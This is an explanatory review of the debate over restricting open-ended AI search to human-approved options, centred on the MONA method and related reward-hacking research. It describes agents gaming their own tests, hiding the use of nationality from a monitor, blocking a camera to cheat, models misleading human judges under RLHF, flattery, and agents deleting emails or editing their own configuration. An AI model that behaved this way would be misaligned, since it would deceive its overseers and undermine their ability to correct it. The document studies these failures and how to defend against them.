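# Keeping AI exploration within human-approved regions: safety benefit or discovery cost

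## What it means to keep a search within approved regions

Open-ended search keeps producing new things, such as designs, skills, theories or programs, without a fixed final goal. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer writes down an objective, such as winning a game or labelling images correctly, and training adjusts a system until it scores well. The usual model for open-ended search is biological evolution, and researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike processes in software, have long tried to reproduce evolution's inventiveness. Developers now build open-ended searches on top of large language models and apply them to science, software and robotics.

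People can steer an open-ended search by rewarding or allowing only what they approve of. This makes the search easier to predict, but it may exclude good results that nobody would have approved in advance.

A laboratory system could propose new materials and the experiments to test them, read the results and propose again, with no target property. Parts of such a system exist. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) describes language-model agents that explored a simulated process for growing thin films, with no other objective. In one run, an agent identified which two of the unnamed chemicals build up a film layer by layer. It missed that another chemical could etch the film away, and used that chemical as a cleaning agent.

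In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that does something similar with existing datasets and no physical laboratory. It generates a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses how surprising the result is to decide where to look next. To measure surprise, the system asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result, and counts a hit when the model's average belief crosses 50%. Across 21 datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each, it found 5–29% more hits than rival search methods, and about two-thirds of its hits also surprised human experts. This kind of search is unsteered because it follows novelty or measured results alone, and no human approves what it tries.

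"New" needs a definition, because a random-number generator also never settles into a pattern. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. The output must be both novel and learnable. It is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point will later meet output that is harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the past output helps the observer predict later output better. Television static is not novel, because an observer who has learned that it is uniform noise has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

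Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering could learn a lot, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge would find nothing new in them. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. AdA is an agent that trains on a huge family of simulated 3D tasks, and its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training.

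For the materials system, the relevant observer is the chemist who decides what it may try. Novelty means that she cannot foresee everything the system will send her. Learnability means that she can come to understand it, though perhaps only after seeing the result. Approval and open-endedness are compatible, because she can approve an experiment that she would never have thought of. But if she approves only what she already expects, the search is no longer open-ended for her.

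### Three ways to fence a search

One way to keep a search within approved regions is to reward it for steps that people approve of. Developers collect human judgements, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as an approval reward, a training signal for how good a step looks to an overseer before anyone knows its consequences. An outcome reward, by contrast, comes from what happened, such as a won game, a proof that checks or a material that passed its test. Approval rewards for research ideas are recent. *IdeaReward* (2026) presents a model for scoring ideas, along with a benchmark of 3,056 preferences between them, and *TIGER* (2026) fits a reward to a particular researcher's taste.

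Designers can also keep the search close to how people behave. They start from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, usually human behaviour or a model of it, would propose each option. Training then penalises the system more as its own probabilities move further from that distribution. For language models, the trusted source is normally the model before preference training, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a low β lets the model reach high scores but lose variety, while a high β keeps it close to the original model, which suits human preferences less well. A materials system built on a language model starts out partly constrained in this way even without the penalty, because it learned what to propose from human writing.

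People can also define an approved region by listing what is off limits. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for automated laboratories, writes the limits as inequalities over the state of the lab: maximum temperatures and pressures, chemicals that must be kept apart, and zones that a robot arm must stay out of. A controller checks each action the AI plans and replaces any that would break the limits with the nearest action that satisfies them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulated trial run that rejects reagent combinations that could react dangerously.

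An allow-list excludes whatever nobody thought to consider, while a ban permits it. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let a chemistry agent choose which samples to measure on a real instrument, but only after an expert had approved the objective, method, injection volume, budget and set of sample wells. The agent then worked without sign-off at each step, at one point for more than eight hours with no message from a researcher.

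Narrowing is the shrinking of what a search tries when people reward or allow only approved options. It can happen without any rule against an option, because rewards and penalties leave low-scoring options available in principle, but the search almost never tries them. This effect is easier to miss than that of a ban or an allow-list, which sets an explicit boundary.

Preference scores narrow a search in a particular direction, toward the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. They then measured how probable each answer was under a language model with no preference training, as a gauge of how typical it was. Raters gave higher marks for overall helpfulness to the more typical answer. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one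 such model and 0.65 with another (each give or take 0.07), where zero would mean no bias. Training then amplifies the tilt. By their derivation, among options of equal real merit, the trained system proposes option *y* with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where π_ref is the base distribution and β is the drift penalty. Any positive α pushes γ above 1. Suppose that γ is 2, and that the materials system used to propose a familiar oxide ten times as often as an odd alloy of equal promise. After training the ratio is a hundred to one, although nobody ever disapproved of the alloy.

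How much variety a real system loses this way is much less certain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two training lines of the open language model Olmo 3. The preference stage removed 23% of the original model's variety in one line and only 4% in the other, where an earlier stage had already removed most of it. The preference data in both were largely machine-made, so these figures do not measure human taste directly. Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Depending on the model and the data, a model can even end up too varied (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026). The evidence for the raters' bias looks solid, but the people running any particular search would have to measure its effect there.

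### What people like, what they approve and what is safe

Debates about steering tend to conflate the options people like, the options they approve, and the options that are safe.

A rater compares two proposals and picks the more attractive one. *TIGER* warns that a system trained on such choices may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature, or unsupported claims that it has already completed an experiment. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. It also happens with cruder rewards. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. To reduce this risk, *TIGER* rewrites proposals in neutral language before scoring them and adds separate quality checks.

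Approval is closer to a yes-or-no judgement. The approved region is the set of options that human judges, or a model trained on their judgements, would accept before seeing the results. The chemist can approve a dull control experiment and refuse a fascinating one. The region also depends on who is judging. Agarwal and colleagues rejected automated scores for "interestingness" partly because human scientists disagree so much about what is interesting, which leaves little consensus for a model of their opinion to predict.

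The safe region is the set of options that would not cause unacceptable harm, whether or not anyone approves of them. Nobody can observe this region directly. In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) note that engineers usually define safety as preventing unacceptable harm and check it against failures they can list beforehand. Such a list is inadequate for a system that keeps producing novelty. The paper instead calls an output acceptably safe at a given moment if the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen so far, stays under a threshold. That is a sensible working rule, but it describes a well-informed kind of approval, not the safe region itself. The expected harm can be low while the actual harm is high, and a later, stranger output can exceed the threshold even if earlier ones did not.

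Even in a carefully designed system, an approved experiment can be unsafe. The software in Liu and colleagues' laboratory agent checks whether a request falls within the approved limits, the sample exists, the method is on the approved list and the instrument is free. People still have to judge whether the experiment itself is hazardous.

### The four combinations

An option can be approved or not, and safe or not, and a fence does something different in each case.

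Much ordinary laboratory work is both approved and safe, and a search confined to such work can still produce findings. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems for making a dye compound, and chemists reviewed the design. The reaction was already known, and each well held a fifth of a millilitre. Potassium permanganate performed best, and the best wells of the next three oxidants gave less than a tenth of its product signal.

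Other options are approved but unsafe. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads did serious ecological damage without solving the problem. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. People had approved both plans, so limiting a search to approved options would not have excluded them.

Some unapproved options are also unsafe, and the approved region is meant to keep the search away from these. For example, the materials system might select two reagents that would react violently when mixed. Sheth and colleagues give a graver example, in which a search for scientific discoveries finds one that enables dangerous biological agents.

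The last group is unapproved and safe. For many years AI researchers were unsure of the potential of deep neural networks, and a committee choosing research directions by consensus might well have dropped them. They survived partly because the field had several schools working at once and no single approver. Another much-cited example is Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which hardly any professional would have considered. For the materials system, an example would be a compound that would work but that every chemist on the panel rejects.

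Steering makes a search safer by excluding unapproved options that are unsafe, but it also excludes unapproved options that are safe. The discovery cost is the valuable results that a wider search would have found among these safe options and the narrowed one did not. Most of the safe options would have led to nothing valuable, so the number excluded is a poor measure of the cost. The cost is also hard to measure directly, because nobody has seen the missed results.

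When a search with a fixed budget is restricted to an approved region, it spends the effort that would have gone to excluded options inside that region instead. It may find more good options there than it otherwise would have. If any approved options are unsafe, it will also spend more of its time among them, so the restriction could in principle raise the risk from those options while lowering the rest of the risk.

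### Where the question came from

Earlier writers had touched on the dangers of open-ended search, but Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, were the first to relate it to the established problems of AI safety. They described a tension between creativity and control, and asked whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They thought this was difficult because the designer sets only incentives and conditions, like the regulator of an economy, whereas the builder of an ordinary AI system specifies the product. They added that small changes at the start may have unpredictable effects, but that the process might have regularities a designer could learn to use.

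In one thought experiment, two societies try to develop the same technology. The first has a lively basic research community that covers every intellectual interest, and its scientists freely share all their findings. In the second, a central agency controls what scientists work on and limits what they may tell each other. The second society's restrictions seem likely to slow progress badly, but the first is so open that somebody might well publish a better way to build a biological or nuclear weapon.

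Ecoffet and colleagues used the comparison between societies to show that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation that gets the most benefit for the least risk. They did not say which society does better, and they thought the existing evidence was too ambiguous to settle the question. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of an open-ended process after the fact, but the toads and the bees suggest the opposite. They proposed research problems, including how to find good results without ever trying a catastrophic one.

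The thought experiment also has a weakness, because its two societies differ both in who chooses the research topics and in who may read the results. Only control over topics corresponds to keeping a search within approved regions. A society could let its scientists choose their topics and still keep weapon designs secret, or direct their work closely and publish everything.

One claim is that keeping a search within approved regions makes it predictable enough to prevent serious harm, with only a modest loss of discoveries. The opposing claim is that the most valuable discoveries tend to lie where nobody would have approved of looking, so the restriction defeats much of the purpose of an open-ended search. On this view, the restriction also fails to stop dangers that look harmless.

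## The safety case: a search that people can predict

The case for keeping a search within an approved region is about prediction. It runs as follows:

1. People can rarely prevent a harm that they did not foresee.
2. Novel output is, by definition, hard to foresee.
3. When people approve an option in advance, they can foresee roughly what it will do.
4. So a search that tries only approved options is less risky than one that tries anything.

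The usual alternative to predicting problems is to wait until something goes wrong and then fix it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that this approach assumes somebody can notice the bad behaviour, find a repair that does not break the rest of the system, and switch the system off to install it, all before serious damage occurs. They consider these assumptions reasonable for the systems of early 2025 but expect them to fail for more capable ones.

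Containment can also protect people from harms that nobody predicted, as a fume hood protects a chemist from unexpected vapours. Sheth and colleagues recommend containing open-ended AI through measures such as running it in an isolated computing environment and limiting what it can do in the real world. The argument for predictable searches is therefore strongest when their results leave the laboratory or their harms are irreversible.

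### Novelty and the limits of a safety check

The claim that novel output is hard to foresee comes straight from the definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues proposed. In symbols, let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error that an observer who stops learning at time *t* makes in predicting the output at a later time *T*. Novelty then requires that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

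In an open-ended system, every future output is eventually followed by a less predictable one, which is why Hughes and colleagues call such systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". Sheth and colleagues restate this in terms of probability. Under common measures of error, a larger error means the observer had given the output a lower probability.

The formula, however, holds the observer's knowledge fixed, while a chemist supervising a materials search keeps reading its results. If the search is also learnable, each result improves her predictions of later ones. She may forecast next week's experiments well even if her forecasts for next year are useless. Because of novelty, she cannot approve the whole search at the start. Whether she can keep up depends on how fast she learns compared with how fast the search changes, which the definition does not specify. Hughes and colleagues point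 out that if the output becomes too complex for people to understand, the search stops being learnable for them. It is then no longer open-ended from their point of view, so people who want discoveries also have a reason to keep the search understandable.

Sheth and colleagues' definition of safety, which caps the harm that an observer expects, fits the same framework. If *h*(*A*) is the harm that an output *A* causes, and *M*ₜ is everything the observer has learned by time *t*, the estimated risk of an output at a later time *t*′ is

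$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[\,h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\,],$$

and a safety certificate fails when an early output stays within the cap ε but a later one exceeds it:

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

Suppose the chemist checks the materials system's first hundred compounds, all stable oxides, and finds nothing to worry about. Her finding applies to similar compounds. If the system later turns to azides, many of which explode, she can infer almost nothing about their safety from those results.

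The formula does not quite fit this story. The observer makes both risk estimates at time *t*, so the formula describes someone who already expects the later output to be too dangerous and could stop the search in time. An output is more worrying if its estimated risk was low at time *t* but it turns out to be harmful. To cover that case, the definition would need to include the actual harm or an estimate that the observer makes later.

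Novelty also doesn't guarantee that a certificate will ever fail. A program that composes ever stranger chess problems could satisfy the definition of novelty forever without hurting anybody. Sheth and colleagues concede a similar point about human values, that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment. But novelty does weaken the evidence for safety, because a record of safe output supports predictions about similar output, and a novel search keeps moving away from what it produced before. This matters a great deal where a few possible outputs would be disastrous, but very little for chess problems. Sheth and colleagues similarly accept more exploration in art and games than in science or robotics.

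Their real-world incidents are less convincing evidence for this argument. In one, a software agent deleted emails from a user's inbox after a routine that condenses its working memory dropped the instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. But anyone could have foreseen that an agent with access to an inbox might delete emails. The incidents support a different worry, that a limit set at the start may not last if the system can lose or edit it.

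Sheth and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to keep exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe and cap how much each output may differ from the last. This requires a measure of difference that reflects danger, which is hard to find. For example, methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogens, but methanol is far more poisonous. Farquhar and colleagues make the same objection to penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour, because the size of the drift has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

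Sheth and colleagues ask for safety analysis before deployment, with limits that depend on the application. They do not conclude that developers should confine open-ended search in general.

### How MONA works

The argument still requires people to foresee what approved options will do, and whether they can depends on how they give their approval. The most precise proposal is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Farquhar and colleagues note that ordinary training does not keep an agent to strategies that human experts can understand. Much research on oversight tries to widen the range of strategies experts can understand. MONA instead keeps the agent within that range, even if the people in charge could not recognise bad behaviour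 when they saw it.

The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward through at least two steps that work only in combination. Suppose the materials system's reward depends on an instrument's readings. On Monday the system adjusts the instrument to read too high, and on Tuesday it measures a sample. Neither step alone earns the inflated reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state *s*. At step *i*, the agent should pick the action *a* that maximises

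$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^{2} r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_{T}\big].$$

This is the current reward *r* plus all the reward the agent expects through the last step, *T*, with γ setting how much later rewards count. Suppose the adjustment earns nothing on Monday and makes Tuesday's reward 10. Cleaning the instrument also earns nothing on Monday, but leads to an accurate reward of 6 on Tuesday. If later rewards count in full, the adjustment has the higher total, 10 to 6, so training reinforces it.

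Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, so the agent maximises

$$r(s_i,a).$$

Both of Monday's actions now score zero. The agent has no reason to tamper with the instrument, but it has no reason to clean it either, or to do any other useful preparation. MONA therefore adds an approval reward, and the agent maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a).$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The chemist gives cleaning a 3 because clean instruments produce good data. She can't see what the odd adjustment is for, so she gives it a 1, even if she doesn't suspect tampering. Cleaning wins by 3 to 1, and Tuesday's reward doesn't affect the comparison.

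An approval reward alone would not achieve this. Developers often score each step of an agent's work and then train the agent on the total. An agent trained this way learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high reward later, which can include a well-disguised hack. MONA trains the agent without crediting an action for rewards that come later.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this link using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to something that earns it reward. In ordinary training, the action *a* at step *i* is linked to the reward at every later step *j*:

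$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j.$$

The ordinary agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval at step *i* count towards the decision at step *i*. No chain to either passes through a later state, so the agent no longer has an incentive to arrange later rewards.

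The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making the chemist believe that an action will turn out well. This is single-step reward hacking, and MONA does not prevent it. A familiar example is a chatbot that flatters its users. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and fix a single-step hack more easily than a multi-step one, if each step is small enough for them to evaluate accurately.

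Removing the incentive for a behaviour also does not rule it out. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good on its own, and then exploit the result. Or it might pursue reward hacks because of a character its developers instilled in it, regardless of what this training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones that training searches for. This seems plausible, but they do not prove it, and they say that the method comes without guarantees.

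A second theorem implies that approval does not have to limit an agent to human performance. If the approval for each action equals the total reward that a human expert would go on to collect after it, and training works perfectly, the MONA agent collects at least as much reward as the expert from every starting point, while a perfect imitator would only match the expert. However, real overseers rarely know how well they would do after each possible action.

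### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings where they could measure good behaviour separately from the reward. In the two settings with language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only the ordinary agent learned from how its first step affected the reward for its second.

In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Another language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The setup represents work where people rely on the AI to help define success. Because the model could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left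 room for training to improve it.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Given a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value. On average over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

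Filan (2025) questioned this result in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the method's developers. Filan asked why the MONA agent would avoid trivial tests, since they are still correct. Lindner replied that the model does not tend to write trivial tests at first, and that MONA does not push it towards them. The scoring model probably also favoured thorough tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The difference between the methods is real, because the ordinary agent had the same scorer and still learned to cheat. But MONA's good behaviour was also partly due to what the scorer favoured and how the model wrote tests to begin with.

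The second setting was a loan decision. A model summarised an application, and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

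$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The ordinary agent scored above the limit of what is possible without using nationality, while almost never triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA agent scored about at the limit, and the same change did not affect its performance. The researchers ran each method five times.

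The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still concealed it. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the round when it detected a box going in, so the intended result was one box. An agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop. Because this agent already knew the hack, MONA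 must have stopped the cheating by changing the agent's incentives, not merely by keeping it from discovering the hack.

Bad approval can also be worse than none. In the grid, agents without any approval cheated less than agents whose approval contained a lot of random error, though they had to look further ahead to solve the task at all.

In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled into honest bidding under both methods, so there was no lasting collusion to prevent.

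These results are good evidence for the mechanism in small settings. They are weaker evidence about the kind of search this debate concerns, because every task had a fixed goal and a known right answer. In the grid, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so there was nothing for the agent to discover. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations and had not achieved them.

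### Follow-up work in 2026

Heath (2026) returned to the camera grid in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's published data, neural-network agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA, they never cheated and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed these figures from the data without repeating the full training, then replaced the ideal approval with approval that a program had learned from examples. The best agent trained with learned approval never cheated, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

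This could mean that imperfect approval keeps agents safe but makes them much less capable, or that the agents had barely learned anything. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly did a single run per setting. He notes that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The learned approval also relied on a classifier that estimated how likely each action was to belong to a cheating strategy. A developer who can build such a classifier already knows what the cheating looks like, but MONA's main intended advantage is that it works without that knowledge.

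Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the problem that MONA addresses but did not test MONA itself. They placed language models in simple grid worlds where the visible reward differed from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one world, the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. They then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap.

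Their explanation complicates the safety case. The models were competent from the start, so they quickly settled on strategies that earned high rewards and never discovered the safer ones. An overly narrow search therefore contributed to the unsafe behaviour, although human approval had not narrowed it. Neither prompting the models to explore nor adding a training term that favours varied choices solved the problem, so the remedy is not simply to search more widely. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that trying fewer things is safer in itself, because safety depends on whether the safe strategies are among those the agent tries.

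### Approval that depends on outcomes

Some ways of approving an action bring reward hacking back, such as simulating the rest of the task and approving the action if the result is good. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. After the agent wrote its summary, a separate copy of the model, which did not learn during training, made the loan decision. The quality of that decision determined how much approval the summary received.

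The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the other model to use nationality, even though training was still myopic. In the theorem's terms, the approval had created a new chain of arrows from the agent's action through its consequences to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. Developers can choose how far ahead the agent optimises and how closely approval follows outcomes, so the amount of protection varies.

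Filan raised a related objection about overseers who use only their own judgement. An AI might propose a new company structure, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without seeing that they would come from something shady. The overseer would then approve the proposal, and so reward the first step of the hack. An overseer who foresaw neither the profits nor their source would have no special reason to approve, and one who foresaw both would refuse.

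Lindner accepted that approval of this kind would fail. He thought a person would rarely predict an outcome well without noticing the bad path to it, but agreed that a prediction market might. Traders who noticed a hack would bet on a high reward, and the overseer would see only the favourable price.

The safety case therefore requires the overseer to understand how an option would lead to its result, not just to predict the result correctly. Scientists often work without this understanding. A chemist may approve a compound because a simulator gives it a high score, without knowing why the score is high. If the agent is rewarded for her approval, it has a reason to look for anything that raises the score, including the simulator's mistakes.

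### The price of staying predictable

Farquhar and colleagues write that agents trained with MONA will not learn harmful strategies that people cannot understand, but "they will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". They think AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. Which effect matters more, they write, depends on how much good or harm novelty might do and how likely the agent is to learn each kind of strategy.

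It also depends on how well the outcome reward captures what people want. MONA did better on the true goal in the programming experiment because the measured reward was easy to cheat. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so an agent that wins in ways people can't understand has still won. A search for proofs that a computer can check is closer to Go, so myopic training would give up more there and protect against less. A search for materials is in between, because a test can measure a material's strength accurately without showing whether it is toxic.

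Lindner was fairly optimistic about how much an agent could achieve within these limits. He told Filan that he often recognises an excellent research proposal he would not have thought of himself, so an agent trained on his approval might become a much better researcher than he is, though none of the experiments tested this.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify its drawbacks. They recommended closer monitoring instead, but warned about using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal. An agent that has learned to make money by sending out malicious software might respond to such training by disguising the software. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

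Even with weaker systems, they wrote, developers might need MONA if they cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They also expected monitoring to stop being sufficient once agents could hack their rewards in ways that people could not detect, or could not correct before catastrophic harm. MONA might then become necessary, they thought, though it would not be enough without other methods to deal with single-step hacks.

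## When approved does not mean safe

The safety case depends on people being able to foresee roughly what an approved option will do. In its strictest form, it requires every approved option to be safe. The cane toads are a counterexample, because people approved their release and it did harm. Judges might still be right often enough for their approval to be useful. Whether they are depends partly on the search, because rewarding a system for approval also rewards it for finding options that judges approve by mistake.

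### Judges who can be fooled

An option that only looks good earns the same approval as one that is good. MONA leaves this incentive in place because it does not prevent single-step hacks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far language models learn to exploit this incentive under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human judgements.

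In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained the models on automated stand-ins for human judgement, then paid people to decide whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five readers had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

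After training, people judged the models' outputs correct 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
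| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more convincing evidence. They also wrote convoluted programs that passed the few tests people thought to try.

These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training setup cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could not reward correct answers over persuasive ones. The original team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper does not mention it.

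Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general chat preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model but cut the passages short again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. So the original result was fragile. They did not rerun the other two versions or the study with human judges.

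The corrected experiment supports the safety case because training made the model more accurate when both it and its judge had access to the facts. But a chemist who approves experiments from a one-page summary may be more like the judge in the original setup, who could assess only how convincing the argument was.

Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings. A well-known example of a model that pleased people too much is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. By then, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

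Even an honest judge with a full description may not know how an option will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant had access to the features of three products, and the customer had to rely on its advice. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

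When the judge rated the assistant right after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction but pushed the average real score below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant said that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When the judge first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and the real score rose together. A language model played both customer and judge during training, but Liang and colleagues report that the method also improved outcomes and satisfaction in an online study with human participants.

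This remedy conflicts with a finding from MONA's loan experiment, where basing approval on outcomes brought reward hacking back. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so what the assistant says there cannot make the forecast too optimistic. But an agent could still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

### Staying close to human behaviour

A developer who does not trust the judges can instead keep the search close to a base distribution of human behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the system takes action *a* with probability π(*a*), and a model that imitates people gives it probability ξ(*a*), then

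$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)}.$$

The divergence is large if the system often takes actions that the imitator gives very low probability. If the imitator gives an action zero probability, a system with any finite limit on its divergence can never take that action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because the limit is on divergence from the imitator, not from the people it imitates.

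Suppose a technician would never open a certain valve. The imitator was trained on only a finite record of her work, so it gives opening the valve a probability of 1%. A system that matches the imitator perfectly will also open the valve 1% of the time, and its divergence will be zero from the imitator but infinite from the technician.

More careful imitation does not solve this. For every hypothesis about how the technician behaves, a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and different ones afterwards. Her record contains no evidence to distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those that a shorter computer program can express. "Behave like the technician until the first power cut, then do whatever maximises the reward" is only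 slightly longer than "behave like the technician", so the imitator has to give it some weight.

Their theorem makes this precise. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before, *U* the system's measure of success, and *v* any value below the best that the system could expect to achieve. Once *E* happens, there is a policy that achieves more than *v* and whose divergence from the imitator is, up to a constant factor for the choice of units, at most

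$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)).$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ(*h*) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives the rival hypothesis at least a millionth of its total weight. Even this small weight matters, because the system incurs the 20 bits only once and can then follow the new policy indefinitely while adding almost no more.

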